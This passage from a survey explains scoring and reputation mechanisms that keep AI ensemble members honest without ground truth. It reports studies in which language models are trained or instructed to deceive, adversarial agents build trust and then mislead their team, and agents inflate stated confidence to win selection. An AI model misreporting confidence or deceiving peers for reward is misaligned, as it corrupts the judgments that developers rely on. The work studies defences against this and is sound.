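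| Behavior | Plain agreement | Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| First always says yes, second honest | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| First reverses its answers, second honest | 0.32 | 0.65 | −0.18 |

The subtraction also gives members a reason to report unusual answers. When only 10% of correct answers are yes, a member that sees yes has an expected reward of 0.38 − 0.26 = 0.12 for saying yes and 0.62 − 0.74 = −0.12 for saying no.

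If the two members are right with probabilities p and q and their errors are independent, the expected reward is

2(2p − 1)(2q − 1) × P(yes) × P(no)

If a member raises its accuracy from 80% to 90% while its peer stays at 80%, its expected reward rises from 0.18 to 0.24, even though the developer never learns which answers were right. The reward is smaller when one answer is correct much more often than the other. If yes is correct on only 10% of questions, two members with 80% accuracy each have an expected reward of 0.065.

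Rewarding informative agreement is much like scoring each member's accuracy individually, except that it doesn't require ground truth. Like individual scoring, it ignores what a member's answer adds to the group's. It also depends on members making independent errors, since those that make the same mistakes agree more often and receive higher rewards.

The scheme assumes that the questions are independent and look alike in advance, that members are right at least half the time, and that they don't know which peer they will face. Uninformative equilibria still exist, but they earn no reward, and Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium earns a higher reward than the one with full effort and honest answers. They also show that this equilibrium is essentially the only one if each question has even a small chance of being answered by a trusted member who is honest and right more than half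 the time.

### More than two answers

The same rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose two graders use four equally common grades. They give the same essay the same grade 45% of the time, and grades in the same half of the scale 85% of the time. If they report honestly, they expect a reward of 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. If both instead report the lowest grade for every essay they place in the lower half and the highest grade for every other essay, they expect 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35, so they earn more by discarding information.

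The problem arises whenever one participant's answer makes some other answer from the peer more likely than usual. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students gave one another in 17 online courses and found this pattern on most of the questions with three or more possible grades.

Their remedy, correlated agreement, pays for every pair of answers that is positively correlated, not only for identical ones. In the example, it pays whenever the two grades fall in the same half, so honest graders now expect 0.35, the same as graders who merge grades. Shnayder and colleagues call this weaker guarantee "informed truthfulness", meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and that ignoring the evidence pays strictly less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is the strict best response to an honest peer when no two answers have the same pattern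 of positive and negative correlations. The two low grades in the example share a pattern, so merging them does not reduce the expected payment.

The developer must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated, but doesn't need to know how strongly. It can estimate this from the reports, though with a finite number of questions the guarantee then holds only approximately.

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) removed this requirement. For yes-or-no questions, its score uses a table that counts how often two members both said yes (a), both said no (d), or disagreed in each direction (b and c). The table's determinant is ad − bc. The developer splits the questions into two batches, computes the determinant for each, and multiplies the two. Each member's reward is the sum of these products over its peers.

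A member that always says yes leaves one row of the table empty, so the determinant is 0. A member that reverses every answer flips the sign of both determinants. Their product stays the same, so the score can't distinguish this member from an honest one.

With C possible answers, 2C questions are enough to make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. Earlier schemes that needed no knowledge of the correlations required infinitely many questions for an exact guarantee. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of shared information, is not a polynomial in the joint probabilities, so no fixed number of questions gives an unbiased estimate of it. The squared determinant is a polynomial, and the two batches give an unbiased estimate of it.

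The score can be imprecise even though the guarantee is exact. In the balanced example with four questions, the expected payment is 0.18² = 0.032, but the actual payment is zero 92% of the time. Kong proves that if at least three members are informative and their errors are independent given the truth, the more informative of any two earns more on average. A developer could use this result to rank members without ground truth, but would need many more than four questions. The proofs also assume that each member follows the same rule on every question and that members don't communicate.

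### Language models that help predict one another

A table of counts can't handle long written answers, since two models almost never write the same text. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use another language model, the "expert", to measure how informative one answer is about another. For an answer Aₛ from one member and Aₜ from another, the first earns

ln P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ)

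where P is the probability that the expert gives to the second member's exact text, with and without seeing the first member's answer. The prompt includes three earlier questions with answers, so the expert can learn how each member tends to respond. If seeing Aₛ triples the probability of Aₜ, the member earns ln 3, or 1.10. If it halves the probability, the member loses 0.69.

When the expert's probabilities are correct, the expected reward is the mutual information between the two answers, which is 0.066 in the balanced example. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium rewards any member more. Their proof assumes that all the models share a prior.

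A second theorem allows their priors to differ if there are enough members and experts. The number needed depends on how strongly one answer can change the probability of another and how far the priors can differ. If these two bounds add up to 1 on a log scale and there are four possible answers, limiting the gain from lying to less than 0.1 with 95% probability takes about 720 members and 720 experts. The main experiments used a handful of members and one expert at a time, so this theorem does not explain their success.

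The first experiment tested whether the reward can identify better models. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered 37,079 questions in 85 domains, and Mistral-7B, with only 7 billion, was the expert. The larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between average score and average accuracy by domain was 0.50 overall, but it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.82 in biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The answers usually ran to several hundred words, so the score depended more on the models' reasoning than on their final choices.

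The second experiment used the reward for training. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on ratings from a model that judged each answer directly restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But the same peer prediction training did little for a Llama that had not first been trained on deceptive answers.

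### A weak expert against a weak judge

A third set of experiments compared the peer prediction reward with a judge's ratings for detecting deception. The members were copies of one model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, some instructed to answer honestly and others to write false but convincing answers. Experts and judges had between 0.135 and 7 billion parameters. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was widest, including gaps of more than 100 times. This trend also held for a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback.

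Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable expert can work out much of the answer itself, so another member's answer has little effect on its prediction. A weak expert depends heavily on what it reads, so helpful answers earn larger rewards and misleading ones incur larger penalties.

The results for individual pairs of models are less consistent. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions when the members were Qwen2.5-7B, and on 54% when they were the same size as the expert. But with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert, the honest Qwen2.5-7B outscored the deceptive one on only 44%, worse than chance, even though the members were more than twice the expert's size.

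Detecting dishonesty also differs from detecting mistakes. The next table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with correctness for members with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

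Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations are always low when one variable can only be right or wrong, but that can't explain the negative ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to receive higher rewards than right ones. So a developer with a judge about as capable as the members should use it. Peer prediction is more useful when the members are far stronger than any model the developer trusts, and even then the developer needs some questions with known answers to choose a good expert.

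### Models that check one another's verdicts

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied Kong's determinant score to language models. One model proposes answers, and three evaluators, each a model with 7 billion parameters, report whether each answer is correct. The evaluators receive the determinant score for batches of eight questions. Over ten rounds, an algorithm adjusts each evaluator's probability of saying "correct" to raise its score, without changing the model's weights. The evaluators' majority vote is the joint answer.

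The next table shows accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. The alternatives also end in a majority vote, and one of them rewards each checking model for agreeing with the model that proposes answers.

| Test | Members before | Members after | Best alternative | Joint answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 70.5–90.4% | 90.9–91.7% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 57.2–82.9% | 85.0–86.2% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
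| MMLU (general knowledge) | 42.4–62.7% | 68.2–69.0% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15.2–17.4% | 20.1–23.7% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The joint answer beat the best alternative on every test, but on GPQA, which has four options per question, it still scored below the 25% expected from guessing. On the other three tests it also beat the best member's starting accuracy, by 1.4 to 8 points. The two weaker members improved most and ended level with the strongest.

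The members still seem to share many errors. If their errors were independent, three members with these accuracies would have a correct majority on about 77% of MMLU questions, but the actual figure was 70.7%. Chen and colleagues assume that errors are independent given the truth because the models run separately, but separate models can learn the same mistakes from similar training data.

It is also unclear how much the determinant score contributed, because there was no comparison in which the same three models were rewarded simply for agreeing with one another. That reward might have moved the weaker models toward the strongest just as well. The proof that the members converge on honesty assumes that they start close to it and stay close.

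### Markets that settle on a later report

Peer prediction produces separate reports that the aggregator still has to combine. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead adapt the market scoring rule so that members build one forecast without ground truth. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last k members receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns the usual payment for changing the forecast, but with the final forecast r in place of the outcome. A member that moves the probability from q₀ to q₁ receives

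r ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

A member that moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.25 if the market closes at 0.9 and loses 0.26 if it closes at 0.3. In the uninformative equilibrium, nobody ever moves the forecast, so nobody earns anything.

The last member's forecast can stand in for the truth because that member has seen everyone else's forecasts and has its own evidence. But an earlier member can influence the final forecast, and it has a reason to exaggerate because matching forecasts score higher when they are confident. Two forecasts of 0.9 score −0.33, while two of 0.7 score −0.61. Hiding the earlier member's report from the last member doesn't solve the problem, because the earlier member then gains by moving its report toward the shared prior.

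Srinivasan and colleagues solve this problem by paying a member for its forecast only if enough others report after it. Each later member adds independent evidence, which dilutes the effect of an earlier exaggeration on the final report. With enough later evidence, honesty is strictly a member's best strategy, provided that the others are honest. For members that are right 80% of the time on balanced questions, the formula requires nine later members (k = 9). In an ensemble of ten, only the first member would be paid for its forecast, so the design suits much larger groups. It also assumes that members share a prior, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent given the truth.

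An ordinary market that settles at its own closing price lacks this protection. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, compares such a market to a bubble and finds no good evidence that it works. In one apparent success, traders bet on whether studies would replicate. The replications were taking too long, so researchers paid the traders at the final prices, but the traders had expected their payments to depend on the replication results.

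Osipov and Osipov (2026) argue in *Collective Intelligence in Science* that probabilities alone can carry too little information, even when members report them honestly. Suppose a hypothesis and two alternatives are equally likely. One expert knows that the first alternative is false, and another knows that the second is false. Each gives the hypothesis a probability of ½, although together they could prove it. If they announce their probabilities and update repeatedly, they may settle on 1 if they think their evidence is different, or stay at ½ if they think it is the same.

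Their proposal adds a chat to a play-money market so that experts can state what they know. A random draw settles the market, with the chance of "yes" equal to the final price. They argue that experts can reach an equilibrium in which they share their evidence and trade as if the truth would settle the market. The argument is theoretical, and language models may not behave this way. The models in Galanis's markets often hid or misstated their signals in the comments, even though the correct answer settled those markets.

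## The case for weighting members by track record

When correct answers do arrive, the developer can also use them to set each member's reputation weight, rewarding good forecasts with more influence over later ones. The scheme needs no payments or deposits, but the same members must answer many questions.

People already compete for this kind of reward. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of FiveThirtyEight, a website that averaged election polls and gave more weight to pollsters with good records. It also published its ratings, and pollsters with low ratings could lose business. An AI member could face the same incentive if its developer trains it on the weight it receives, or if its provider earns money each time a router picks it.

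### Multiplicative weights

The standard rule gives every member a starting weight of 1. After each question, it multiplies each member's weight by 1 − ηℓ. Here ℓ is the member's loss on that question, from 0 to 1, and η, which is at most ½, sets how fast the weights change. The joint forecast is the weighted average of the members' forecasts. Suppose η is ½, the loss is the Brier score, and three members score 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6 on every question. Their shares of the total weight then change as follows.

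| Questions answered | First member | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 53.7% | 36.0% | 10.3% |
| 20 | 83.1% | 16.8% | 0.1% |

The rule comes with a guarantee. If M is the total loss of the joint forecast, m is the total loss of the best of N members, and the loss is squared error, then

M ≤ (1 + η)m + (ln N)/η

To prove this, let L be the weighted average of the members' losses on one question. Each question multiplies the total weight by 1 − ηL, which is at most e^(−ηL), so the final total is at most N·e^(−ηΣL). The final total is also at least the best member's weight, which is at least e^(−η(1+η)m). Together, these bounds give ΣL ≤ (1 + η)m + (ln N)/η. The squared error of an average is never more than the average squared error, so M is at most ΣL.

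Suppose the best of ten members has an average loss of 0.15. The joint forecast's average loss is then at most 0.187 over 1,000 questions with η = 0.12, and at most 0.154 over 100,000 questions with η = 0.012. The joint forecast's total loss minus the best member's is called the *regret*, and a rule has "no regret" if the regret per question shrinks toward zero as the number of questions grows. The guarantee holds for any sequence of questions and outcomes, even one that an opponent chose to make the rule fail.

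The weakness is that the comparison is with the best single member, which a good ensemble should outperform. A member less accurate than the others loses its influence, as it does under WALLA, even if its errors are independent of theirs.

### Members that want weight

Roughgarden and Schrijvers studied members that report whatever maximizes their expected weight. If the rule multiplies a member's weight by f(p, r) when it reports p and the outcome is r, the member maximizes the expected value of f. Honest reporting is therefore always its best choice if and only if f is a proper scoring rule. The factor 1 − η(p − r)² is a proper scoring rule, so multiplicative weights with the Brier score keep such members honest.

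If members are scored by absolute error, which FiveThirtyEight mainly used to rate pollsters, each does best to round its forecast to 0 or 1 rather than report its true belief, as in Brier's rain example. Suppose one member gives an event a probability of 0.49 and another is certain it will happen. Their beliefs average 0.745, but they report 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

Misreporting by selfish members can do a lot of damage when the aggregator has to answer yes or no. With honest members, the standard rule's long-run number of mistakes is at most twice the best member's total absolute error. With selfish members, it can be four times that error. Suppose one member always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the joint answer is wrong on all T questions. One of the two members is wrong at most T/2 times. If that member's belief was close to 0.5 whenever its report was wrong, and correct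 and certain otherwise, the total error of its beliefs is only about T/4, a quarter of the aggregator's T mistakes.

Replacing absolute error with a proper score called the spherical rule lowers the worst-case factor from 4 to about 3.41. But Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no rule of this kind that rewards honest reporting can reach the factor of 2 that is possible with honest members. Under mild conditions, rules that don't reward honest reporting can't reach it either. Letting the aggregator choose its answer at random would bring the regret to zero if members were honest, but it doesn't when they want weight. So members' desire for weight worsens the guarantee if a developer judges the joint forecast by absolute error, but not if the developer uses the Brier score.

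### When only the share counts

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that a member's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so doubling every member's weight changes no one's influence. If members want a larger share, honest reporting is no longer their best strategy under multiplicative weights, even with the Brier score.

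Suppose three members have equal weights and η is ½. The first believes an event has probability 0.5, and the other two report 0. If the event happens, the other two lose half their weight, so a given amount of weight is worth a larger share. The first member therefore has slightly more to gain from a good score in that case, and its best report is about 0.533 instead of 0.5. This raises its expected share only from 38.55% to 38.57%.

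Freeman and colleagues remove the distortion with the Weighted-Score Update, which multiplies each member's share by

1 − η(ℓ − ℓ̄)

where ℓ̄ is the share-weighted average of all the members' losses. The shares always add up to 1. This is the weighted-score wagering mechanism with influence in place of money, and each member automatically stakes a fraction η of its share on every question. As in that mechanism, a member's own loss counts equally whatever the outcome, so the first member's best report is 0.5 again. In fact, *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that every honest rule that updates shares directly must amount to a wagering mechanism in which payouts equal stakes.

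The rule encourages honesty with little loss of accuracy. Its regret over T questions is at most 2√(T ln N), which grows at the same rate as the best possible regret for general losses. In the run above, the first update gives shares of 37.2%, 34.7% and 28.1%, close to those of the standard rule. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of 267 American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, where it performed almost identically to multiplicative weights. Both did worse than Hedge, a variant suited to squared error that has no guarantee of honesty. Every rule received the same forecasts, so the test didn't measure whether rules that encourage honesty would elicit better ones.

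*No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) extends the approach to choosing a team, which is closer to what an ensemble needs. Keeping a separate record for every possible team would be slow, because 30 models can form 142,506 teams of five, so the paper develops faster methods for two kinds of team score. One kind adds up the members' individual contributions, and the other allows each new member to add less as the team grows, as happens when members share knowledge.

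The Weighted-Score Update keeps members honest only if they look no further than the next question. A member that cares about its influence beyond that can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gains in Freeman and colleagues' examples were negligible. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first no-regret rule that keeps such members honest, provided that they regard the questions as independent.

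Their rule resembles the lottery that Witkowski and colleagues proposed for contests. Before each new question, it goes through every past question, picks a member at random for each, and gives that member a penalty point with probability ½ + ℓ/4. The member with the fewest points makes the next forecast. The added randomness makes the rule slower to identify good members. With N members, its regret grows with √N instead of √(ln N). For 100 members, these factors are 10 and about 2.1, before constants and a further logarithmic factor.

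### Members that want to look skilled

So far the developer has followed a published formula, but evaluators often just form an opinion of how well informed someone is. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) shows that experts who care about this opinion hide some of what they know, even when the evaluator later learns the truth and reasons perfectly.

In the simplest case, the answer is yes or no, and the expert's evidence points to the right answer with an average probability of a. A correct report makes the expert look more skilled, so the expert gives the answer it thinks more likely. Its report reveals its evidence only if that evidence is strong enough to outweigh what everyone already believed, which requires the prior probability of yes to be between 1 − a and a.

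Suppose a is 80% and the prior probability of yes is 90%. An expert whose evidence points to no still thinks yes has a 69% chance, so it says yes. If nine experts have independent evidence and seven of them have evidence that points to no, the combined evidence puts the probability of yes below 1%. Yet all nine have reason to say yes, so the evaluator learns nothing from their answers. Under a fixed proper score for probabilities, an expert whose evidence points to no would report 69%, and the aggregator could infer its evidence from that report.

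The same reasoning can produce herding. If the prior is 50% and the first two experts honestly say yes, the probability of yes rises to 94%, and the third says yes whatever its evidence. In an earlier two-expert model, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) found that the second expert could not report honestly. They attributed this mainly to their assumption that skilled experts tend to see the same evidence, which makes disagreement look like a lack of skill. Ottaviani and Sørensen found the same problem even when the experts' evidence is independent given the truth.

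Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence can take many values, complete honesty is impossible in equilibrium except in special cases. In their main examples, experts shift their reports toward what people already expect, because an extreme forecast looks like it came from poor evidence. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) analyzes a version in which an expert can credibly convey only the direction of its evidence. For instance, it could reveal that it expects inflation above 3%, but not whether it expects 3.1% or 6%.

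A laboratory experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, supports part of this theory. People reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reports were honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that explicit payments could restore honesty if the evaluator could verify reports. For an ensemble, setting weights with a formula based on a proper score is safer than letting a person or a judge model decide which members seem well informed.

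### False and fresh identities

Weighting by track record also requires each member to keep one identity. In the run above, after 20 questions, the best member's weight has fallen from 1 to 0.603 and the worst member's to 0.001. If the worst member returns under a new name with a weight of 1, it gets 58% of the total weight. An attacker can also enter under many names at once. Giving newcomers almost no weight prevents both attacks, but it also means that good newcomers have little influence on the joint judgment.

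Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, offer a compromise for websites that combine users' ratings. As in a market scoring rule, members change a standing forecast in turn, and the system records how much each change raised or lowered the error. Their "influence limiter" shrinks a member's next change until the most harm it could do is no greater than

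the member's net benefit so far + c/n

where n is the number of false identities the system must withstand and c is the total harm it can tolerate. No identity can do more than c/n of net harm, so n identities together can't exceed c. A member that drops a bad record for a new name just uses up another of the n identities.

Suppose c is 1, n is 100, and every question starts with a forecast of 0.5. A new member reports 0.9. Moving the forecast to 0.9 would raise the squared error from 0.25 to 0.81 if the event didn't happen, but a newcomer can raise it by at most 0.01, so the system moves the forecast only to 0.51. If the event happens, the error falls by 0.0098, and the member's limit on the next question nearly doubles. After seven correct calls in a row, the member can move the forecast to 0.9. If n is 1,000, this takes eleven correct calls.

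The amount of information that the limiter discards from an honest member grows only with log(n/c). Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must discard about this much in the worst case, because a well-informed newcomer at first looks just like a lucky guesser. So no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of false identities, and an open platform needs some way to limit new identities.

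The limiter also restricts members that build trust in order to abuse it. An attacker can help on seven questions and then mislead the group on the eighth, but its net harm over all eight can't exceed 0.01. However, this sum counts every question equally, so an attacker could earn its influence on trivial questions and use it on an important one. Resnick and Sami also leave open how to stop a member from misleading those that report after it, since the limiter measures only the immediate effect of each change.

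Some platforms have agents rate one another. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulates such a platform, including agents that answer correctly at first and then always wrongly. On average, faulty agents' final scores were within 0.017 of their true accuracy. The platform caught nearly all the lying agents as long as low-rated agents still received some questions, because those questions produced the ratings that exposed them. But the scores became much less accurate once enough agents gave false ratings.

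Track records based on agreement with the group have a similar weakness. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a system in which agents gain reputation when their votes match the final decision, but concedes that its argument for the system is circular because it assumes that honest agents already hold most of the weight. Reputation can therefore increase honest agents' influence only if they are already in the majority.

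### Credibility scores in teams of language models

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested teams in which three of the five members tried to mislead the others. After each question, the system multiplies a member's credibility score by 1 + η × contribution × reward. The reward, from −1 to 1, measures the quality of the team's answer. The member's contribution is either its Shapley value or a judge model's estimate. The rule therefore credits a member for its effect on the group's answer, which multiplicative weights does not do.

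Giving the members' credibility scores to the model that wrote the final answer raised accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, from 65% to 75.5% with Qwen2.5-7B members. With Llama 3.2-3B members, using the scores and also arranging the team by credibility raised accuracy from 23% to 43%. Accuracy fell by 7 points in one test with Mistral-7B, though Ebrahimi and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. Honest members could prevail against a majority of attackers because a stronger model outside the team, GPT-4o mini, set the reward by scoring the final answers. The results therefore depend on having a judge that the attackers can't influence.

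The members never saw their contribution scores, which was meant to stop them from gaming the system. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) also hides trust scores from the agents. The system's owner sets each score to the square of the agent's accuracy on warm-up questions, so 80% accuracy gives a trust of 0.64 and 50% gives 0.25. The owner grades the answers agents gave before seeing anyone else's, so an agent doesn't lose trust because others misled it. In one version the scores then stay fixed, which would let an attacker behave well during the warm-up and betray the group afterward. Another version updates them on a random 20% of later questions.

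*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such betrayals and five other attacks on an ensemble in which three of ten members were malicious. The system adjusts each member's historical weight by the estimated quality of its current answer. That estimate is based partly on agreement among members and partly on a small checking model. A second model looks for signs of manipulation, and a cap limits the total weight of members that run on the same underlying model. The next table compares MiniRep with the best of seven alternatives, which included a plain vote and several older reputation systems.

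| Test | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition math), accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro (programming), accuracy | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions (labeling emotions), exact matches | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

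MiniRep had a clear advantage only on MATH. On the programming test, when members first built trust and then attacked, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight cases and tied in two, but the gains were only 1 to 3 points on 100 tasks. The researchers compared whole systems, so the improvement may come from checking the current answers rather than from the track records. When no members attacked, a plain vote was the best alternative on three of the four measures, so the older reputation systems gave no advantage on those measures even though the members differed in ability.

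### Confidence as a bid for selection

A member's influence can also depend on how confident it says it is in its current answer. Many systems ask each agent for its confidence and pass on only the most confident answers. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) shows why a proper score may fail to keep agents honest about their confidence.

Suppose an agent believes its answer has a probability q of being right, but must report q + d to be selected. Selection is worth b to the agent, and its Brier-based score has a weight of η. The exaggeration costs ηd² in expected score, so it pays whenever

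b > ηd²

If b is 1, η must be at least 100 to discourage an exaggeration of 0.1, and at least 10,000 to discourage one of 0.01. An agent close enough to the cutoff gains by exaggerating, however large η is.

Zhou and colleagues tested six agents on 200 web-search questions: two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They selected the two most confident agents on each question. They fixed each agent's search results and initial confidence, described a reward, and asked for a final confidence. Promising agents a benefit just for being selected raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, compared with asking again without a reward. Of the agents that had been below the cutoff for selection, 95.8% moved above it. Adding a proper score to the reward reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% of the agents below the cutoff still moved above it.

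In this test, b and η were both 1, so an agent that knew the cutoff could gain by crossing it from almost any distance. The models that stayed below it reported more honestly than the reward encouraged. In a second test, a calculator showed the models the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the same proper score.

The remedy has three parts. The first, which Boutilier proposed in 2011 as compensated proper scoring, subtracts the benefit of selection from the agent's payment, so that being selected is worth nothing in itself and the proper score again favors honesty. The second credits a selected agent if its answer is right and charges it for displacing others. The third checks only a random sample of answers, whether or not they were selected, and scales up the payments for those it checks so that expected payments stay the same. Zhou and colleagues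 call the whole scheme audited pivot scoring.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and a rival reports 0.6. An agent that believes 0.5 could win the place by reporting 0.61. Under compensated scoring, this lowers its expected score by 0.11², or about 0.012. The displacement charge raises the expected loss to 0.112, because the agent also expects a credit of 0.5 but loses the 0.6 that the rival's answer was expected to be worth. An agent that believes 0.7 expects to gain 0.1 by reporting honestly and winning the place.

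The table shows how far the final reports were from the agents' initial confidence and how many agents crossed the cutoff.

| Reward | Calculator | Average distance | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked again) | No | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection | No | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and proper score | No | 0.225 | 51.6% |
| Selection and proper score | Yes | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Compensated proper scoring | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
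| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Most of the improvement came from compensation. Adding the displacement charge slightly reduced crossings, but it also lowered the share of questions on which the system selected the same agents in the same order as under honest reports, from 92.5% to 85.5%. Both schemes were tested only with the calculator, so these results don't show that models would be honest if they had to work out the payoffs themselves.

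The charge was more useful when agents miscalculated. In simulations that added errors to the payoffs, it reduced mistakes that changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%. It also helped when the developer misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, although both schemes did poorly. The selection then matched honest reports 46.5% of the time with the charge and about 15% without it. Both schemes matched 100% of the time when the benefit was exactly right. Sparse checking also adds risk. When each answer had a 10% chance of being checked, more than half of the rounds had no checks, and payments varied far more than under full checking.

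Zhou and colleagues also compared these schemes with a reward for marginal contribution in a simulated test of diagnosing database faults. Agents that maximized this reward misstated their confidence by 0.344 on average, slightly more than under the uncompensated proper score, but the correct diagnosis was selected in 82.7% of cases, compared with 62.7%. Audited pivot scoring removed the misstatements and reached 90.7% accuracy.

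However, honest confidence does not guarantee a good selection. When the search agents first discussed their confidence with one another, their probabilities became more accurate on average but less useful for deciding which agents to select. Their Brier score improved from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the selected search results fell from 0.453 to 0.364 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof of honesty assumes that agents fix their answers before stating their confidence, don't collude, are indifferent to risk and care only about the current round. It also assumes that the developer knows exactly how much an agent benefits from being selected. The last two assumptions are hard to meet when track records determine future influence. If being selected gives an agent a chance to improve its record, part of the benefit comes in later rounds, and the developer would have to estimate and subtract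 that part too.

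## Do individual rewards make groups less accurate? Models and human experiments

The main objection to individual scoring is that it draws every member to the same evidence. Most examples so far have treated each member's evidence as fixed. Several researchers have simulated how members choose their evidence under different rewards, and others have paid people in different ways and measured how much they copied one another.

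In all the simulations, a yes-or-no outcome depends on many factors, as economic growth does. Each member can watch only one or a few of the factors and votes based on what it sees. Members then receive rewards and change what they watch, often by copying others who earned more. The researchers vary the reward and record how often the majority is right.

### A fixed reward or a split prize

*Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulated groups of 101 members under two rewards. A fixed reward pays a member 1 for every correct vote. A split prize divides a fixed sum among all the members who voted correctly, so a correct vote earns more when fewer members are right. In some runs members learned alone, and in others they could also copy members with higher earnings. The table shows how often the majority was right when five factors mattered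 equally.

| Reward | Members learn alone | Members can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 87.39% | 84.83% |
| Split prize | 96.35% | 95.44% |

The average member was right about 68.75% of the time in all four cases, so the differences come from how evenly members spread over the factors. With an even spread, the vote would always be right. Under a fixed reward, all five factors bring the same reward, so nothing stops members from drifting toward some of them by chance. Under a split prize, a neglected factor brings a larger reward, which draws members back.

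The split prize does less well when one factor dominates. Suppose four factors have weights of 5, 2, 2 and 2, and each is equally likely to point to yes or no. The outcome follows the first factor unless the other three all point the other way, which happens on one question in eight. If 40% of members watch the first factor and 20% watch each of the others, the majority vote is always right. But Hong and colleagues calculate that under a split prize, about 72% of members settle on the first factor and about 9% on each of the others. The majority vote then always matches the first factor, so it is right only 87.5% of the time.

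With nine factors of random importance, the group was right about 90% of the time under the best combination, in which members learned alone and those who were correct split a prize. Across the four combinations, the more accurate the individual members were, the less accurate the group was. Making each share of the prize shrink with the square of the number of correct members improved group accuracy only a little.

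### Ten thousand factors

Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, extended the comparison to as many as 10,000 factors with random weights. Each member watches one factor and votes the way that factor indicates. Mann and Helbing also added a third scheme, the minority reward, which rewards a member only for being right when fewer than half of the members are right. The table shows where members settled with 10,000 factors. The figure for the fixed reward is calculated from the model's assumptions.

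| Reward | What members watch | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | Almost all watch the most important factor | About 51% |
| Split prize | The most important 10% of factors | About 65% |
| None (members spread evenly) | All factors equally | About 80% |
| Minority reward | All factors, in proportion to their weights | Nearly 100% |

A rough calculation shows why a split prize leaves most factors unwatched. Let βᵢ be the weight of factor i, between 0 and 1, and let ρᵢ be the share of members that watch it. In a large group, the expected reward for watching factor i is approximately

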